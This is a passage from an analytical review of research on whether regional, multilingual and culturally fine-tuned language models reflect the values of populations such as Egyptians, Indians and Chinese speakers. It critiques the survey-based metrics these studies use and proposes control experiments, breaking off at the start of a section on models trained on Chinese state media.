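| United States, asked in Arabic | 62.29 | 51.12 | −11.2 | −10.6 |

Averaged over the two languages, AceGPT's partial-credit score was 1.5 points higher than LLaMA-2's for Egypt and 10.3 points lower for the United States. Egypt therefore gained 11.8 points relative to the United States, but almost nine tenths of that gain comes from the lower United States score. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some knowledge of American culture during its adaptation to Arabic.

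The prompting effects in the same data are smaller. Asking in a country's own language changed the partial-credit score by these amounts:

| Model | Egypt, Arabic minus English | United States, English minus Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| AceGPT-Chat | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | −3.3 | +1.6 |
| mT0-XXL | +1.5 | −4.6 |

The American losses are at least twice as large as any of these, but the Egyptian gain of 4.8 points is only slightly larger than the biggest of them. Telling GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist about the respondent's background before answering raised its score for Egypt in English from 48.3 to 51.0. That increase of 2.7 points is a little over half the Egyptian gain.

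The effect of the prompt's language also depends on a model's training. Asking questions in Arabic rather than English lowered LLaMA-2's fit to Egypt by 3.3 points and raised AceGPT's by 3.3. AceGPT may have learned Egyptian attitudes from Arabic text and draw on them when the question is in Arabic, or it may just read Arabic better. If it had acquired general knowledge of Egyptians, we would expect its answers to English questions to improve as well. They improved on exact match but got slightly worse on partial credit.

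The choice of score changes other conclusions too. On exact match, AceGPT fitted Egyptians better than Americans, averaging 29.7% for Egypt and 27.7% for the United States. The team's statement that all four models fitted Americans better holds on partial credit. The results also depend on the exclusion of cases in which a matched pair agreed. With those cases restored, AceGPT's average partial-credit gain for Egypt disappears (−0.2 points) and its exact-match gain shrinks from 5.2 points to 2.7, while the American losses hardly change.

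Some of the pattern may come from AceGPT answering less consistently than LLaMA-2. On a scale where 100 means that all four wordings of a question drew the same answer, AceGPT scored 62 in English and 67 in Arabic, against 79 and 74 for LLaMA-2. Inconsistent answers would lower a high score, such as LLaMA-2's for the United States. They would have little effect on LLaMA-2's exact-match scores for Egypt, which at 23% to 26% were already about what guessing would produce with four options. Inconsistency can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because AceGPT's gain for Egypt was larger in Arabic, where its consistency was closer to LLaMA-2's.

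A comparison with mT0-XXL also suggests that a model can fit Americans less well without fitting Egyptians any better. mT0-XXL's average score was 7.6 points lower than LLaMA-2's for the United States and 0.4 points lower for Egypt. The team attributes mT0-XXL's weak American results to the "curse of multilinguality", a loss of quality that can occur when many languages share one model's parameters.

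AceGPT and LLaMA-2 also differ in their post-training. The published recipe for AceGPT combines continued pretraining on Arabic with fine-tuning on Arabic instructions and feedback from a reward model tuned to local culture and values. This feedback directly targets what the survey measures. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only post-trained models because the models had to follow the survey instructions. It's therefore unclear how much of the 4.8 points came from the Arabic text and how much from the later tuning.

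The test was also narrow. Each prompt named the respondent's country and region, so the scores measure how well a model imitates Egyptians and are weak evidence about its default answers. Nguyen and Ahmad did ask the smaller AceGPT for its default answers, in English, but they couldn't place it on the map. Eight of the 30 questions concerned trust and confidence in institutions, two concerned religion, and none asked about abortion, divorce or homosexuality. ChatGPT worded the questions from short descriptions, and some were garbled, such as "Are you uncertain whether immigration in your country increases the crime rate?"

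### Llama 2 and Baichuan2 looking at paintings

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, crossed the same two factors with a much sharper contrast in training languages, though they tested how models interpret images instead of surveying their values. They connected an image encoder to the seven-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese model Baichuan2, each trained on about two trillion tokens. Llama 2's text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan2's was a balanced mixture of the two. They then trained both models on the same images with equivalent captions in English, Chinese or a mixture.

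The task closest to a question about attitudes was naming the emotion that a painting evokes. English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators had labelled the paintings, and the hardest set contained those that one group found pleasant and the other unpleasant. The team divided each model's accuracy on the English speakers' labels by its accuracy on the Chinese speakers' labels. A ratio of 1 means no tilt, and a higher ratio means a Western tilt. In the table, "matching captions" means that the captions were in the language of the question.

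| Language model and language of the question | Match with English speakers | Match with Chinese speakers | Ratio, matching captions | Ratio, bilingual captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English | 24.9% | 7.2% | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2, Chinese | 20.7% | 8.4% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Baichuan2, English | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Baichuan2, Chinese | 30.6% | 24.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two percentage columns are for matching captions. The bilingual captions better isolate the effect of prompt language, because the same model answers in both languages. Switching from English to Chinese lowered Llama 2's ratio from 4.4 to 2.1 and Baichuan2's from 5.5 to 1.2. It also raised the match with Chinese speakers by 3.7 percentage points for Llama 2 and 20.2 for Baichuan2. The Chinese prompt therefore had a much larger effect on Baichuan2, which had been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

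The training effect was also clear when the question was in Chinese. Replacing Llama 2 with Baichuan2 lowered the ratio from 2.5 to 1.2 with matching captions, and from 2.1 to 1.2 with bilingual ones. Much of this drop was due to general competence in Chinese. With bilingual captions, Baichuan2 matched the Chinese speakers' labels 15.5 points more often than Llama 2 did, and the English speakers' labels 10.3 points more often, so the relative gain for the Chinese speakers' labels was about five points.

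Ananthram and colleagues also conclude that more Chinese text in pretraining reduces the Western tilt on subjective tasks even when the question is in English. The evidence is weak. The drop in the ratio from 3.4 to 2.7 on the disputed paintings was not statistically significant (p = 0.081), though the drop from 2.2 to 2.0 over all the paintings was. With bilingual captions, however, Baichuan2 had the stronger Western tilt in English, at 5.5 against 4.4 on the disputed paintings and 3.4 against 2.6 over all of them. Ratios this high are also sensitive to small changes in accuracy, because their denominators are accuracies of only 4% to 15%.

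The choice of language model made no significant difference in one factual task, naming household objects from around the world. In another, answering questions about pictures, Baichuan2 significantly reduced the tilt only when the questions were in Chinese and the comparison was between English-speaking countries and China. In that case, the ratio fell from 1.50 to 1.17.

The team looked for a mechanism by translating the models' internal states at each layer into the nearest words. When the models worked in Chinese, Llama 2's states in one late layer corresponded to about 46,600 English words and no Chinese ones. Baichuan2's corresponded to about 17,300 English and 10,100 Chinese words. This supports the idea that Llama 2 writes Chinese while working largely through English. But Baichuan2's decoded words in that layer were still closer to the English annotators' explanations of their labels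 than to the Chinese annotators' explanations.

Baichuan2 and Llama 2 are more closely matched than most pairs of released models, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data mixture. Baichuan2 has a vocabulary of 125,000 tokens, while Llama 2 has one of 32,000. Their developers say little about the corpora beyond which languages they contain, and Baichuan2's developers give few details of its preference training.

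### Whether regional models fit their regions

Regional models are built or adapted for a particular country, language or region. If training text passes on the values of the people who wrote it, a regional model should match its own population's values better than a global model. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fluent but Foreign* with six Indian and six global models.

When given plain English prompts, every model built for Indians was farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States is. Sarvam-M was the closest of these models, but Mistral 3.1, the global model it was adapted from, was closer. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20% closer to India and the Indian ones only 6%. These positions are more reliable than those from a single prompt because the team used ten system prompts and collected ten answers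 to each. However, it gave extra formatting instructions to models that followed directions poorly, so the prompts were not the same for every model.

The team then used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ to measure each model's similarity to both populations, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. None of the 11 models it could score, out of 12, leaned significantly towards India, and three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards the United States. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training did not give the models Indian values.

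Their own scores look more favourable when each Indian model is compared with the global model it came from. The relative gain is the rise in similarity to India minus the rise in similarity to the United States.

| Global model → Indian model | Similarity to India | Similarity to the US | Relative gain for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | +0.04 |
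| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | +0.03 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | +0.13 |

All four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their predecessors, and in three pairs similarity to India rose more than similarity to the United States. But a model can make such gains by giving every answer equal probability, which takes no information about Indian opinion. For example, one question is how great a danger Iran's government poses to peace. Indians spread their answers widely (13% said a great danger, 33% moderate, 31% small and 23% none), while Americans mostly chose the first two options (51%, 37%, 9% and 3%). On those figures, Sarvam-M's answers have a similarity of about 0.46 to India and 0.83 to the United States. A model that gave each option 25% would score about 0.86 for India and 0.62 for the United States.

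The method can also produce an even spread artificially. The team averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options to cancel out any preference for the first or last option. If a weak model always picks option A, averaging gives exactly 25% for each of four options. Two of the models that came out as neutral between the countries, Gajendra and Airavata, may be weak in this way. They scored 37% and 36% on three-option scenarios about etiquette in India, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

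Tests of knowledge give little sign that the Indian models had learned much about India:

| Global model → Indian model | Accuracy on 46 questions about India | Accuracy on 20 questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

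The team's analysis, which used 120 answers to each question, found Aryabhatta's improvement significant, but three percentage points on 46 questions is little more than one question. The largest change was in the hardest version of the etiquette test, which names only the country. Sarvam-M answered 35% of the Indian scenarios correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral 3.1. For example, Sarvam-M accepted passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

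The same weakness appeared in ordinary use, when the team asked 115 Indians to write short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and it suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day. One line in the system prompt saying that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, which its regional training had not done, but the descriptions around them remained generic or exotic.

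Regional models in East and South-East Asia have not matched local survey responses either. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared each persona with one survey respondent, whereas Yao and colleagues compared models with whole samples from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire on ten basic values. Role-play prompts brought ordinary, regional and culturally fine-tuned models closer to the people they were imitating, but all three kinds remained farther from the full human sample than random subsets of that sample were.

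The simulated answers were also less varied than people's own. In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to participants' own values. This may limit how much local text can do, because people write a great deal about what they are supposed to believe. However, the comparison does not measure a training effect, because it does not test each regional model against its predecessor.

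### Some evidence in favour of multilingual text

Kim and Baek (2024) report the most encouraging result in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*. They asked several families of openly available models 209 World Values Survey questions, naming one of 55 countries in each prompt. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1, averaged them by question, and correlated the models' averages with people's.

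Most models' values matched those of Western countries best. The Yi models, which a Chinese company trained on large amounts of English and Chinese, correlated markedly better with non-Western countries than the other models did. Llama 3, with more than 5% of its training text in over 30 languages other than English, correlated better with Asian countries than Llama 2 did. The Llama comparison used models without chat tuning, so differences in post-training can't explain the improvement.

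Differences other than the language mixture can explain why some models match people's answers better. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so Llama 3's training data also included far more English, including English text about Asia. Yi came in different sizes from the Llama models, and Kim and Baek found that larger models correlated better with people's answers. They also found that phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained partly on text generated by other models, did better than the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. A model can therefore improve on this measure without a more multilingual data mixture.

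Correlation can also overstate how closely a model matches a country's values. People almost everywhere say that cheating on taxes is wrong, so a model that ranks such questions sensibly will have some correlation with every country. A model that was 0.5 points too permissive on every question would still have a perfect correlation. Because the prompts were in English and named the country, the study tested the models' knowledge of other populations more than their default answers.

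*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) examined whether models that handle a language better also answer more like its speakers. It compared the distributions of answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with World Values Survey data. Alignment improved clearly with capability in Portuguese, but the pattern was inconsistent in other languages. Newer or larger models in a family differ in much more than their data mixture, so these results are evidence about capability, not reweighting. They do count against the common practice of treating a regional model's language benchmark scores as a sign that it has absorbed the region's values.

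### Why regional training may have little effect

Agarwal and colleagues think the main problem is too little local text. Developers usually add a modest amount of text in Indian languages to a model already trained on a huge Western corpus. The stronger results for Yi and Baichuan2, whose developers pretrained them on large amounts of Chinese text, are consistent with this explanation. Krutrim fits less well, because an Indian company appears to have pretrained it from scratch, yet its similarity was 0.35 to India and 0.46 to the United States. This would be strong evidence against the explanation if Krutrim's training text was mostly Indian, but it may have been mostly English web pages.

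The local-language text may also contain little about local culture. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added small amounts of original text, such as 6,000 Hindi how-to articles. Such training could teach a model to follow instructions in Hindi without teaching it anything about Indian families or politics. Translation alone would not explain why Gajendra also lost ten points on questions about the United States, which looks more like general damage from the extra training. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on translated Hindi and another on the same amount of original Hindi.

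Adapted models also inherit much from their predecessors. Sarvam-M's closeness to India on the map appears to come from Mistral 3.1, which is slightly closer. Comparing Sarvam-M with, say, Llama 3.1 would wrongly attribute that closeness to Indian training. Comparing a regional model with its own predecessor is therefore more informative than ranking regional models against global ones. Inheritance can also hide a real shift, because a model that starts far from India can move a long way towards it and still end up closer to the United States.

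Post-training complicates even comparisons between a model and its predecessor. Kim and Baek found that chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi matched people's answers much better than the versions without chat tuning. Agarwal and colleagues compared each Indian model with the instruction-tuned version of its predecessor, although the Indian developers had often started from the version without instruction tuning. They argue that the comparison is fair because instruction tuning adds no factual knowledge. This argument may hold for questions about customs, but Kim and Baek's results suggest that it doesn't hold for questions about values. Post-training may also suppress answers that a model learned from local text, so a survey of the finished model could miss them.

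The last explanation is the language itself. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested how well models pick out names, foods and places in matching Arabic and English passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it identified 99.9% of Western places and 98.6% of Arab ones. The model evidently had information about the Arab places but had trouble recognising them in Arabic.

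A shortage of Arabic text can explain only part of this. The models did poorly with rare names, but in Arabic they also did poorly with words that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus. Many of these are ordinary words with several meanings, such as *makloube*, which is the name of a dish but also means "flipped". Naous and Xu found that the problem was worse when a model's vocabulary stored such a word as a single token, which happens more often in models with larger Arabic vocabularies.

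These tests measure recognition, not values, but they complicate any survey that uses the local language. A model might learn a population's attitudes from local text but misinterpret the survey question about them. Asking in both languages, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, helps to detect this. If extra Arabic training improves a model's answers only in Arabic, a plausible cause is better comprehension of the questions. An improvement in both languages is harder to explain without some change in what the model has learned about the population.

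## Further training on text from one community

Researchers who train an existing model further on text they chose know exactly what they added, which is rarely possible when comparing released models. In NileChat, El Mekki and colleagues added text about Egypt and Morocco, some of it written by another language model to convey local values.

### Stories in the voice of survey respondents

The team built 1,200 profiles from the answers of Egyptian and Moroccan participants in the World Values Survey. One describes Hatem, a 29-year-old labourer in rural Egypt with no formal education, who prays several times a day, is cautious with people and rates his satisfaction with life at 3 out of 10. The team gave each profile, with a local news or Wikipedia article, to Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model Command R+. Writing in dialect as that person, the model produced a story, personal essay, blog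 post, review or conversation. It generated about 1.5 million Egyptian and 750,000 Moroccan texts, or nearly 1,900 per profile.

Command R+ was prompted to reflect the person's values but keep to the content of the article, which can leave little room for values. Hatem's blog post is about koshary, a dish of pasta, rice and lentils, and explains that cooks in Alexandria use yellow lentils instead of black ones. In another published sample, a Moroccan farm worker's conversation is about a sewerage project near Casablanca. A reader could learn dialect and local facts from texts like these, but little about how far the writer trusts strangers.

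The persona texts were also a very small part of the corpus:

| Text | Billion words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English educational web pages | 51.57 | 52% |
| General standard Arabic | 29.12 | 29% |
| French web pages | 9.42 | 9% |
| English educational text translated into the two dialects | 4.10 | 4% |
| Existing web pages and Wikipedia in the two dialects | 2.20 | 2% |
| Mathematics and code | 0.82 | 0.8% |
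| Dialect in Latin letters | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| Persona texts | 0.61 | 0.6% |
| Local news in standard Arabic | 0.57 | 0.6% |
| Pages on local culture found by web search | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the team's stated total of 98.57 billion words. Some persona texts also appear in the row for dialect in Latin letters, but even if they made up that whole row, their share would be only 1.3%.

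### Results by topic

El Mekki and colleagues compared NileChat with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 13 groups of World Values Survey questions, asked in the local language. The score was the share of a country's respondents who gave the same answer as the model.

NileChat scored higher for both countries on ten topics: economic values, ethical values, happiness, science and technology, corruption, migration, security, political regimes, social trust, and social norms and stereotypes. Its score on religious values rose only for Egypt, and its score on political interest and participation rose only for Morocco. Its score did not rise for either country on the postmaterialism index, which is based on whether people put order and economic stability ahead of free speech and a say in decisions.

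Each country had gains on 11 of the 13 topics. If every topic were equally likely to go up or down, a country would have at least that many gains only about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the topics are not fully independent.

The Moroccan result on religion is surprising because the profiles describe religious practice in detail. Qwen may already have been choosing the most popular answers on religion, which would have left little room for improvement. Alternatively, articles about food and sewers may have conveyed few of the writers' beliefs.

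Better comprehension could explain much of the rest. On a reading test with four options per question, the same training raised accuracy from 51% to 73% in Egyptian Arabic and from 41% to 70% in Moroccan Arabic. NileChat also learned facts about the two countries. Its answers to questions about local culture, which another model rated out of 10, improved from 2.9 to 5.7 for Egypt and from 2.3 to 5.9 for Morocco. AceGPT's 13-billion-parameter version scored lower on Morocco (4.8) but slightly higher on Egypt (6.1).

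The team scored the survey answers only against Egyptians and Moroccans, so the gains may not be specific to those two populations.

### Training and testing on the same survey

Both the profiles and the test came from the World Values Survey. The profiles state people's answers to some of the survey's questions, such as how important religion is to them and whether they trust most people. The survey's national samples can be as small as about 1,000 people, so 1,200 profiles may cover a large part of the two samples the team scored the model against. If those answers reached NileChat through the stories, a higher score would show that it had learned this survey's results. It might do no better on another survey, or when an Egyptian asks it for advice.

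NileChat's training was much less direct than training on the survey's questions and answers, because the persona profiles reached the model only through text that Command R+ wrote in character. It would be an interesting finding if opinions could pass from a profile to a model through a story about an unrelated subject. However, the experiment can't show that they did, because NileChat was trained on the persona texts together with almost 100 billion words of other material. The persona texts may also contain Command R+'s own stereotypes of Egyptians and Moroccans.

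The two models also differed in fine-tuning, since the comparison model used its developer's own post-training. About 133,000 of the team's 2.6 million instruction examples were questions and answers about local heritage, so the team's fine-tuning may have contributed directly to the cultural gains.

Four additional runs would separate these explanations:

| Control run | What a difference from NileChat would measure |
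|---|---|
| Replace the persona texts with the same amount of ordinary dialect text | The effect of the persona texts |
| Keep the dialect and the articles, but give the profiles Swedish respondents' answers | Whether the opinions in a profile reach the model |
| Skip the continued pretraining, but keep the fine-tuning and merging | The effect of the whole new corpus |
| Leave half of the survey's topics out of the profiles, and test on those topics | How much of the gain depends on the overlap with the test |

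The second run would be the most informative. If a model trained on those stories moved towards Swedish opinion while still answering in Egyptian Arabic, neither language nor comprehension could explain the shift. A test on an independent survey, such as the Arab Barometer, would complement the fourth run.

These controls are feasible. The continued pretraining took 750 hours (about a month) per run on four graphics processors, and shorter runs might be enough, since reading and translation scores rose mostly during the first 10 billion tokens and levelled off after about 60 billion. The team could also give the survey to the versions of the model saved during training, which would take very little extra compute. If the survey scores rose and levelled off together with the reading scores, comprehension would be the more likely explanation.

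### The same text in different languages

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) varied the source and the language of the added text separately, though on a tiny scale. They mainly used the smallest version, with 300 million parameters, of Google's multilingual model mT5. They call their method fine-tuning, but they trained the model on its original pretraining task of filling gaps in plain text, so it was continued pretraining in the sense used here.

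Researchers trained copies of mT5 on the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia sentences in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian. The sentences were translations of each other, so the language could change while the content stayed the same. The researchers also trained copies on English news from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News. Most of these runs used just 2,000 sentences.

To measure values, they turned World Values Survey questions into 237 sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", and compared the model's probabilities for two answers ("important" and "unimportant"). They did this in 13 languages, of which only Farsi and Korean were also training languages.

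Training on just 2,000 sentences changed 7% to 35% of answers when the text was news or Wikipedia, and 9% to 43% when it was scripture. Among the news sources, the politically neutral Reuters tended to cause the most changes. Training on 10,000 sentences in one language changed 28% of answers on average, from 18% in Romanian to 52% in Urdu. For comparison, mT5 models of different sizes gave different answers to about 20% of the questions.

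Only 14% of these changes were specific to one training language. Within each test language, mostly the same questions flipped whichever language the model had trained on. This is likely because mT5 gave the two answers to those questions nearly equal probability, so almost any further training could change the model's answer. A control run on text unrelated to values, such as technical manuals, would show how many answers flip for this reason alone.

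The direction of change also depended mostly on the test language, with some exceptions. For example, training on the Bible in Farsi moved answers in many test languages in a different direction than training on it in the other three languages did.

Choenni and colleagues then correlated the model's answers with those of people in Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. These are the changes for each country's own language, averaged over the training languages:

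| Language of the questions and country | Change in correlation after the Bible | Change in correlation after the Quran |
|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

In three of the four languages, the model's answers moved further from the opinions of that language's speakers. The gain in German is ambiguous, since training on the Bible raised the correlation between the German answers and Serbian opinion by 0.26. Across all 13 languages, four countries and two scriptures, 55 of the 104 correlations rose and 43 fell, and all remained low, so Choenni and colleagues are generous in saying that the changes mostly improved the match with human answers.

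Further training on the Bible and on the Quran had very similar effects, which suggests that the source mattered little. Religious questions may be an exception, because the pattern of changes across languages differed most between sources on those questions, as we would expect if a religious text's content has some influence on religious answers.

The team also used an attribution method, which estimates how much each training sentence contributed to a change. When training in two languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. If the meaning of particular sentences had caused the change, the overlap should have been larger. But the Bible repeats many of its themes, so different verses with similar content could have had the same effect. The estimates are also indirect, since the team did not retrain the model without the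 influential sentences.

Choenni and colleagues trained a very small model on a few thousand sentences, so we can't extrapolate from their results to NileChat's vastly larger corpus. But they do show that a model's survey answers can change a great deal after training on almost any text. A difference between a model's answers before and after this training is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a particular corpus conveyed its writers' values.

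### Training on survey answers

A more direct approach is to train a model on a population's survey answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, did this for ten cultures, defined by language and country. For each culture, they trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the unchanged original model, on World Values Survey questions and answers. In some runs they added Wikipedia articles about the culture, or examples from NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the relevant local norms.

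To avoid the circularity problem, the researchers tested the adapters on another task, judging whether 68,607 texts in various languages were offensive. Training on the survey raised the Llama 3.1 base model's average score from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's score from 30.0 to 28.0. The base model may have improved partly because it followed instructions better, since its share of unusable replies fell from 20% to 15%.

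Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone homogenises cultural norms. Their main evidence is a score they call C-DIST, which they calculate from the results of every adapter on every culture's test:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ_i M_ii / max_j M_ji

Here n is the number of cultures and M_ji is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's test. If the Korean adapter scores 36 on the Korean test and the best of the ten adapters scores 40, the Korean term is 36/40, or 0.9. The maximum of 1 means no adapter beats a culture's own adapter on that culture's test.

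C-DIST does not really measure homogenisation. Ten identical adapters would get the same results, so each would tie for best on its own culture's test and C-DIST would be a perfect 1. A low value means that the adapters differ, but that another culture's adapter often does better on a test than the adapter for the culture being tested.

The results for the instruction-tuned models show what the added texts did:

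| Training data | C-DIST: Llama 3.1 | C-DIST: Gemma 2 | C-DIST: Qwen2.5 | Offensiveness score: Llama 3.1 | Offensiveness score: Gemma 2 | Offensiveness score: Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey and norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

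Adding descriptions of norms raised C-DIST for all three models, but only Llama's increase was large. Adding Wikipedia slightly lowered C-DIST for two models, and combining all three sources gave the lowest value for Gemma and Qwen. The claim that added narratives consistently make the adapters more distinctive therefore holds only for the norms. The norms' advantage is plausible, because judging whether something is offensive is more like describing how to behave towards an elder at a formal gathering than like rating how important family is.

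Some of the differences between adapters are unrelated to culture. On MMLU, a test of subjects such as mathematics and biology, the adapters for the Llama base model scored from 19.7 (Turkish) to 48.7 (Bengali), although all were trained on the same kind of survey data. If training can change MMLU scores this much, small differences in C-DIST are not good evidence about values. Training on norms alone also reduced Gemma's MMLU score to 8.1, compared with 55.2 when the survey data was included. The survey questions seem to have preserved the model's ability to answer in the required format.

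### Better alignment with less variety

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured homogenisation more directly in *Aligned but Flattened*. They trained six models of four to nine billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as 80 other respondents from each country, described by region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Both groups of respondents answered questions on the same 31 topics, so the test could not show whether a model had learned anything about a country beyond those topics.

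Alignment was the partial-credit score between a model's answer and the real respondent's. Diversity was 100 minus the average partial-credit score between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Training raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, and sharply reduced diversity:

| Model | Diversity before training | Diversity after training | Diversity after training without the US and Australia | Options used per question, before and after training |
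|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| People | 37.9 | | | 3.6 |

The run without American and Australian respondents removed 15% of the training examples, which makes it a small data reweighting experiment. Diversity was even lower than with the full data in four models and slightly higher in the two Llama models, so American and Australian answers can't be the main cause of the flattening.

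Removing the American and Australian data did not help poorly represented groups either. Zhang and colleagues measured alignment with the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst. With the full training data, alignment rose in three models and fell in three, most sharply in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. Without the American and Australian data, it fell below its starting point in all six. Because this group is an extreme case, these results are weak evidence about Nigerians in general.

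Part of the reason alignment and diversity can move in opposite directions is the way partial credit works. One question asks how much people trust those of another nationality. Among the human respondents, 54% said they trusted them somewhat, 27% not very much and 15% not at all, which leaves about 4% who trusted them completely. Suppose for simplicity that every country had these same proportions. Three possible models would then score as follows:

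| Model's behaviour | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Always "trust somewhat" | 79 | 0 |
| Always "do not trust very much" | 74 | 0 |
| Answers in the population's own proportions | 73 | 27 |

The model that reproduces the population's disagreements has the lowest alignment score. Nearly all the trained models gave the second response every time, although only about a quarter of people chose it.

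The example also shows that the diversity score reflects disagreement within countries as well as cultural differences between them. The third model scores 27 even though its countries are identical. A model that picked at random among four ordered options would score 42, above the human figure of 37.9. Some of the diversity before training may therefore have been noise or stereotyping, whose loss matters little.

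Zhang and colleagues' main explanation for the flattening, that the models retreat to the majority view, fits only part of their data. After training on all 14 countries, the models gave the most common human answer 48–58% of the time, up from 39–42%. Gemma 2 used barely more than one option per question but chose the most common human answer only 48% of the time, so its usual answer must often have been a less popular one. This may be partly because the team selected varied responses for training, so the most common answer in the training data was not necessarily the most common one among the people in the test.

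The procedure for recording answers also exaggerates the loss. Zhang and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer. Even a model that had learned the exact proportions on trust would have answered "trust somewhat" for every persona, unless the persona's details made another answer more likely. Age, education and the other details predict an individual's opinions only weakly, so a well-trained model might rarely change its top answer. The team could compare the probabilities the models gave each option to find out whether minority opinions had disappeared or only ranked below the top answer.

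Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a cause inside the models. They recorded the most active neurons in each layer for each question, before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. They suggest that training concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but they acknowledge that it does not establish the cause. A model that has learned to give nearly the same answer to everyone might show a similar pattern.

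Larger models and other kinds of training data have not closed the gap with human samples. Yao and colleagues trained 22 separate adapters for Qwen3.5-27B, each for a single country, and these culturally fine-tuned models fell short in their tests. The training material came from six cultural resources, including judgments derived from surveys and model responses rated by people.

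## Further training on national news and state media

El Mekki and colleagues added text in a new language and text about new places at the same time, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the language fixed and varied the source. They trained copies of one model on three kinds of Chinese text and compared the copies' answers to questions about China's government. The experiment is one of six studies, published together in *Nature*, on whether governments that control their country's media also influence language models.

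### Three kinds of Chinese text

The team started from the base version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They chose it partly because it had learned from very little Chinese, and so from almost no Chinese state media. They then put together three corpora:

- Scripted news consists of articles that Chinese newspapers printed on the central government's orders, using text that the government supplied. Members of the team had identified these articles in earlier research on newspapers from 2012 to 2022.
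- Non-scripted news comes from the same newspapers, which the state also controls, but the government did not write it. The team matched each scripted article with a non-scripted one from the same year, of similar length and on a similar topic.
- Web pages are a random sample of the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web. The team matched them to the scripted articles by length and left out pages that shared much wording with state media.

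The articles were matched only on topics as broad as business and finance, so the scripted ones may still have dealt more with party meetings and leaders than their matches did.

The team trained each copy of the model on one corpus for 1,000 steps of 64 examples and saved a version every 100 steps. They trained only an adapter, using LoRA. To make each saved version able to answer questions, they then fine-tuned it on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. The baseline was Llama 2 with this fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text, so the fine-tuning alone cannot explain a difference between it and the other versions.

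### What the win rate measures

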